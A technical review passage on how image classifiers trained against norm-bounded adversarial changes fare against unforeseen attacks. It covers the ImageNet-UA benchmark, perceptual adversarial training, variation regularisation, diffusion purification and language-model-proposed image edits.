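The six attacks in SCOOTER fooled a model adversarially trained against L∞ changes on 8% to 92% of the photographs, depending on the attack. That range is too wide to support the usual summary that unrestricted attacks defeat norm-based defences. The outcome depends on how a defence handles an image outside its norm ball, and certificates, adversarial training and purification fail there for different reasons.

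### Outside the ball

A certificate does not cover pictures beyond its radius. The brightened photograph was at an L2 distance of 3.88, outside the certified radius of 1.16, so the classifier may label it correctly, but this is not guaranteed. Extending the radius to 3.88 with the same probabilities would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.67, while the whole range from black to white is only 1. That much noise would hide nearly everything in the picture, and the probabilities would fall sharply.

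Adversarial training keeps the loss from rising much inside the ball. For a small change δ, the rise is roughly the gradient times the change, so

$$L(x+\delta)-L(x)\approx\nabla_x L\cdot\delta\le\|\delta\|_\infty\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1,$$

where $\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Suppose that training at ε = 8/255 has pushed the right-hand side down to 0.5 for changes of that size. A black-white edge that moves by one pixel has an L∞ of 1, about 32 times as much, so the same formula allows a rise of 16. A rise of 2.3 is enough to take a network from certainty to 10% confidence. The network may still cope with the moved edge, since few changes are as bad as the worst case, but its training gave it no reason to.

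Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, measured how much the size and kind of change matter. Their CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18 trained at an L∞ limit of 8/255, kept 47.5% accuracy under attacks of that size. Raising the attacker's limit to 12/255 reduced accuracy to 28.1%. Keeping the limit at 8/255 but also letting the attacker warp the picture slightly reduced it to 4.4%. Adding mild recolouring instead of warping left accuracy at 47.5%. Recolouring replaces each colour with a very similar one, so its pixel changes are small, whereas warping moves edges.

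Purification removes what looks like noise from an image and keeps what looks like content. It therefore does not target changes such as recolouring a wall from cream to pale green or showing a chair from above, because the results still look like content.

### Testing defences on attacks they have not seen

Most papers test a defence on the kind of attack they used to train it. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, set up a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, whose rules forbid the defender to train on any of the test attacks. The original version, on 100 ImageNet classes, averaged the results of six attacks:

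- L1 limits the sum of all the pixel changes.
- JPEG changes the coefficients of the compressed picture by a limited amount and then decodes it.
- Elastic warps the picture by giving each pixel the colour of a nearby point.
- Fog and Snow render weather over the scene. The attacker tunes the shape of the fog or the brightness of each snowflake.
- Gabor covers the picture with small striped ripples.

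The attacker tunes each of these by following the victim's gradient, as in PGD.

Snow and JPEG settings have no common unit, so the benchmark's designers calibrated them by how hard they were to resist. On CIFAR-10, they started from a weak setting and kept doubling it until an adversarially trained network fell below 40% accuracy. The procedure for ImageNet was similar, with a lower threshold. Each attack ended up with six strengths. If $a_k$ is the tested network's accuracy at strength $k$, and $b_k$ is the best accuracy that training on that very attack achieves, the score is

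$$\mathrm{UAR}=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}a_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}b_k}.$$

For the JPEG attack, the six reference accuracies range from 85.0% down to 1.1% and add up to 356.2. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1.8, meaning its six accuracies added up to about 6.4, or 1.8% of the reference total. A score near 100 would mean that a network resists an unfamiliar attack about as well as a network trained on that attack.

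Training against L2 changes raised the average score from about 14 to 50.7, although the score against fog hardly improved. Training on both norms took twice the computation and reached 50.9. L∞ training helped less. Raising its limit from 8/255 to 32/255 increased the network's score against L∞ attacks from 82.6 to 88.1 but lowered its average on the six unfamiliar attacks from 42.2 to 31.8.

### The enlarged benchmark

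The later version of ImageNet-UA, which also appeared as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023), has 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Each is a function $A(x,\delta)$ that turns a photograph $x$ and a list of settings $\delta$ into an altered picture. The attacker may choose any settings with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$, so the norm bound applies to the settings instead of the pixels. Eight of the attacks count towards the score. Four of these are JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor, and the other four overlay wood grain, shift colour channels in horizontal bars, scatter coloured polygons and make the picture blocky.

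The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy under these eight attacks at the middle of three strengths. Unlike the old score, it is not divided by reference accuracies, so it is much lower and the two are not comparable.

Kaufmann and colleagues checked that the middle attack strength leaves the class recognisable by having four people label each picture by multiple choice and taking the majority answer. That answer was right for 95.4% of clean pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones. Accuracy was lowest for the shifted colour bars, at 80.2%, and people called 16% of those pictures too corrupted or ambiguous to label.

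| Network | Clean | JPEG | Elastic | Snow | Polygons | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ 8/255 | 54.5% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 5 | 56.1% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 15.4% | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ 4/255 | 76.1% | 39.0% | 23.8% | 30.2% | 2.5% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base, L∞ 4/255 | 76.8% | 52.6% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 8.1% | 25.8% |
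| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 14.3% | 42.6% | 14.2% | 46.2% | 27.7% |

Norm training clearly helps against some of these attacks. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, scores 9.7% at the same size with ordinary training, less than half of what it scores with L∞ training. The protection ranges from good against JPEG changes to moderate against snow and almost absent against polygons, which replace whole regions of the picture.

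Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because it averages 13.9% over the eight attacks, compared with 10.0% for L∞ training. That lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L2 network averages 10.2% and the L∞ network 10.4%. JPEG coefficients are weighted sums of pixel values, so the JPEG attack is probably the closest of the eight to an ordinary pixel change. L2 training also did better on the original benchmark, but two of that benchmark's six attacks were JPEG and L1, so it may have had the same bias.

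DINOv2, a large transformer trained on unlabelled images, has the best score in the table without any adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues take this as evidence that a network can resist unforeseen attacks without resisting norm-bounded ones.

However, DINOv2's accuracy was 15.3% under plain PGD at 4/255 but 0.0% under two attacks from AutoAttack, while the L∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. All the ImageNet-UA attacks use plain PGD, so they may also overstate DINOv2's robustness.

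Norm training does lower accuracy when nobody optimises the attack. With random snowflakes, ripples and similar distortions, the ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy under the eight attacks, the L2-trained one 43.2% and the L∞-trained one 40.6%. Most of this loss comes from lower clean accuracy, since all three networks kept between 73% and 77% of their accuracy on clean images. A car in ordinary snow is therefore worse off with a norm-trained network, because the training helps only when an attacker has optimised the distortion.

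### How far the usual claim holds

An attack's success depends as much on the strength of the defence as on the attack itself. Latent-space attacks did much better against Inception-type networks trained on one-step attacks than against a newer adversarially trained transformer, so success against the older networks is weak evidence that adversarial training fails in general.

Some successes also mean very little, because an attacker with no limit at all can always win. One of the extra attacks in ImageNet-UA, called Mix, blends the photograph $x$ with a photograph $x_{\text{other}}$ of a different class:

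$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot x_{\text{other}}.$$

The attacker chooses the blend $m$ separately for each pixel, from 0, which leaves the pixel unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the pixel from the other photograph. If $m$ is 1 everywhere, a classifier that names the other photograph's class is correct. Somewhere between these extremes, people also start to name the other class. An accuracy of 0% is evidence against a defence only if the attack stopped before that point, which is why Kaufmann and colleagues limited the settings and asked people to label the results.

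A wider defence therefore needs a boundary as well, just a better one than a pixel norm.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, drew the boundary around pictures that look alike. Nobody can compute exactly how different two pictures look to a person, so they used the feature-based distance LPIPS:

$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2,\qquad \phi(x)=\Big(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\ \dots,\ \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\Big).$$

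Here $\hat g_l(x)$ holds the features of layer $l$, rescaled so that the list of features at each position has length 1, and $w_l$ and $h_l$ are the layer's width and height. For example, if a layer has two features per position and an edit turns (3, 4) into (4, 3), the rescaled features are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. In a 10 × 10 layer, this change adds 0.28 to the distance if it happens at every position, but only 0.028 if it happens at a single position.

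The ball now contains every picture with $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$. Projecting onto it is hard, because the distance is itself a neural network, so the main attack uses a penalty:

$$\max_{x'}\ \Big[\max_{i\ne y}\big(s_i(x')-s_y(x')\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big)\Big],$$

where $s_i$ is the classifier's score for label $i$ and $y$ is the correct label. The attack adjusts λ until it finds a misclassified picture inside the limit. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains the classifier on pictures from a faster version of this attack.

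Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT on 100 ImageNet classes against L∞, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring attacks, none of which it had trained on. An image counted as correct only if the network withstood all five. PAT scored 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training. In their study of online workers, LPIPS agreed well with people's judgements across seven kinds of change, but it was a poorer guide in a small study by Shaar and colleagues.

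PAT's advantage over L2 training nearly disappears on ImageNet-UA. Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 26.2% for PAT on 100 classes and 25.0% for a network trained at a large L2 limit of about 18.8. (Their summary gives the baseline as 22.6%, which would still leave a gain of under four points.) The difference between the two tests may come from their scoring. The first test counts an image as a failure if any of its five attacks succeeds, while ImageNet-UA averages accuracy across attacks, so PAT's strength may be that none of the five defeats it especially often.

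PAT is also far from robust inside the perceptual ball it was trained on. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, attacked a PAT network with a general-purpose solver for constrained problems. They capped the attacker's reward just above the point of misclassification, so that the solver would stop increasing the error there and work on keeping the picture within the limit. Every picture it produced stayed inside the LPIPS limit of 0.5 and fooled the network. The attack from the original PAT paper had succeeded on 97.0% of pictures, and its projection-based alternative on 38.5%. The same network kept 40.9% accuracy at an L2 limit of 4.7 and 45.2% at an L∞ limit of about 4/255, so the training had protected it against these much smaller balls.

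Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, doubt that the perceptual distance is what makes PAT work. Internal features respond mostly to the main object, they argue, so an attacker who pays for changes in features will make them in the background. They kept the penalty but replaced LPIPS with plain L2:

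$$\max_\delta\ \big[L(f(x+\delta),y)-\lambda\|\delta\|_2\big].$$

The attacker has no fixed radius and keeps changing an image as long as the added loss outweighs the penalty set by λ, so images that the network classifies confidently change a lot and those it already misclassifies hardly change. With all methods tuned to similar clean accuracy, this approach raised average accuracy on unseen attacks by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points on ImageNet-100 over the best earlier methods. If this result holds up, making the limit soft matters more than making it perceptual.

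### Variation regularisation

Dai and colleagues asked when training on one set of changes should protect against a larger set. Let $S(x)$ be the pictures that the trainer allows for a photograph $x$, and $T(x)$ the larger set available to the real attacker. Their answer depends on how far the network's features $h$ can move within a set, which they call variation:

$$\mathcal V(h,T)=\mathbb E_x\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2.$$

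If $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the average worst-case losses over the two sets, then

$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal V(h,T).$$

The constant σ limits how fast the output of the final layers changes with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss changes with the final scores. The original photograph belongs to both sets, so the features of the worst picture in $T(x)$ differ from those of the original by no more than the largest distance within $T(x)$. Together, σ and ρ convert that distance into a limit on the difference in loss between the two pictures.

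Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be very loose. In most of their experiments, $h$ is the whole network, so σ is 1, and ρ is √2 for the cross-entropy. If the output scores can move by a distance of 3, the loss may rise by up to 4.2, which is more than enough to turn a confident correct answer into a wrong one.

The trainer also can't measure $\mathcal V(h,T)$ without knowing the attack, so Dai and colleagues assume that variation over $T$ is tied to variation over $S$, and that reducing one reduces the other. If the network is linear and $T$ is a ball with twice the radius of $S$, the features move exactly twice as far, but nothing guarantees a similar relationship for a real network and an attack such as warping. Dai and colleagues checked 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18 and found that a straight line with a modest slope bounded the relationship, but only between L∞ and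 L2 balls.

In practice, the method adds λ times the variation over $S$ to the usual adversarial training loss. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In each of the last three columns, the attacker can also use the attack from training. The last column combines all the attacks.

| Training | Clean | Training attack | Plus warping | Plus recolouring | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
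| L∞ 8/255 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, with regularisation | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 48.8% | 12.6% |
| L2 0.5 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 66.5% | 0.3% |
| The same, with regularisation | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 67.3% | 11.8% |

The gain against warping is large for a network trained on no warped images. Clean accuracy falls by up to ten points here, and by 13 for a larger network. The defence still relies on the old norm ball, and assumes that a network whose scores are steady inside it will also be fairly steady outside.

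The regulariser also works with PAT. On ImageNet-UA with 100 classes, Kaufmann and colleagues found that it raised UA2 from 26.2% to 29.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.4%. On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues report that it raised accuracy under the perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8%. However, they used the attack from the PAT paper, and the solver of Liang and colleagues might well lower the 30.8% figure.

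### Purifying a warped picture

Purification does not require knowing the attacks in advance, which makes it an attractive defence against unfamiliar ones, but it can undo only the changes hidden by the amount of noise it adds. The DiffPure paper tested its purification method on warped images as well as norm-bounded changes, and reported that it resisted warping much better than training on L∞ or L2 changes did.

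DiffPure's success against warping is a little surprising, because warping moves content instead of adding noise. When a black-white edge moves by one pixel, the values there change by 255 grey levels, and noise of 60 levels cannot hide that. DiffPure probably succeeds because an attacker's warp moves neighbouring pixels by different amounts, leaving small kinks in edges that the noise does hide and the diffusion model redraws as smooth lines. If so, a smoother warp should survive better. The Elastic attack in ImageNet-UA would be a good test because it smooths its movements. DiffPure's reported accuracy on warped pictures is also probably too high, because it was measured before the stronger attacks on purifiers that considerably lowered its scores under norm-bounded attack.

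### Edits described in words

The attacks in these tests are mostly overlays and distortions that a programmer wrote down in advance. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, let a language model propose the changes. For each photograph, the model suggests one new background, one kind of weather and one change of material or colour, and an image editor carries out each suggestion. The attacker then reads the victim's confidence scores and computes

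$$J=\max_{c\ne y}F_c(x')-F_y(x'),$$

where $F_c(x')$ is the victim's confidence in class $c$ for the edited picture. A positive $J$ means that the victim has made an error. If no edit succeeds, the attacker combines them. Suppose heavy rain gives −0.2 and a beach gives −0.3. The attacker tries heavy rain on a beach, and keeps the combination only if it scores above −0.2. The language model sees which suggestions worked and proposes more like them, up to a limit of 100 queries.

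The attack succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of images across eight classifiers, and successful attacks took only 6 to 14 queries on average. It succeeded most often against the two adversarially trained networks (95.9% and 97.7%). Both are older Inception-type models, one trained with the ensemble method from 2018, so the result is weak evidence about current defences. The success rate against an ordinary ResNet-50 was 94.1%, which suggests that this older training gave no protection against a change of scene.

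The boundary here is a set of instructions that forbid the language model from replacing the object or adding another class. The same model proposes the edits and checks whether each successful picture still has the same main subject. No people checked the pictures. Changing the material is the riskiest of the three kinds of edit, since some ImageNet classes depend on an object's surface appearance.

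The same descriptions often fool classifiers on other photographs. When Song, Go and Jung applied them unchanged to 21,500 new pictures of the same classes, the classifiers got between 31% and 58% wrong. These errors include pictures the classifiers would have misclassified without any edit, so the range partly reflects how accurate each classifier already was. Still, a defender could collect such descriptions and train on them, which Song, Go and Jung suggest as a next step.
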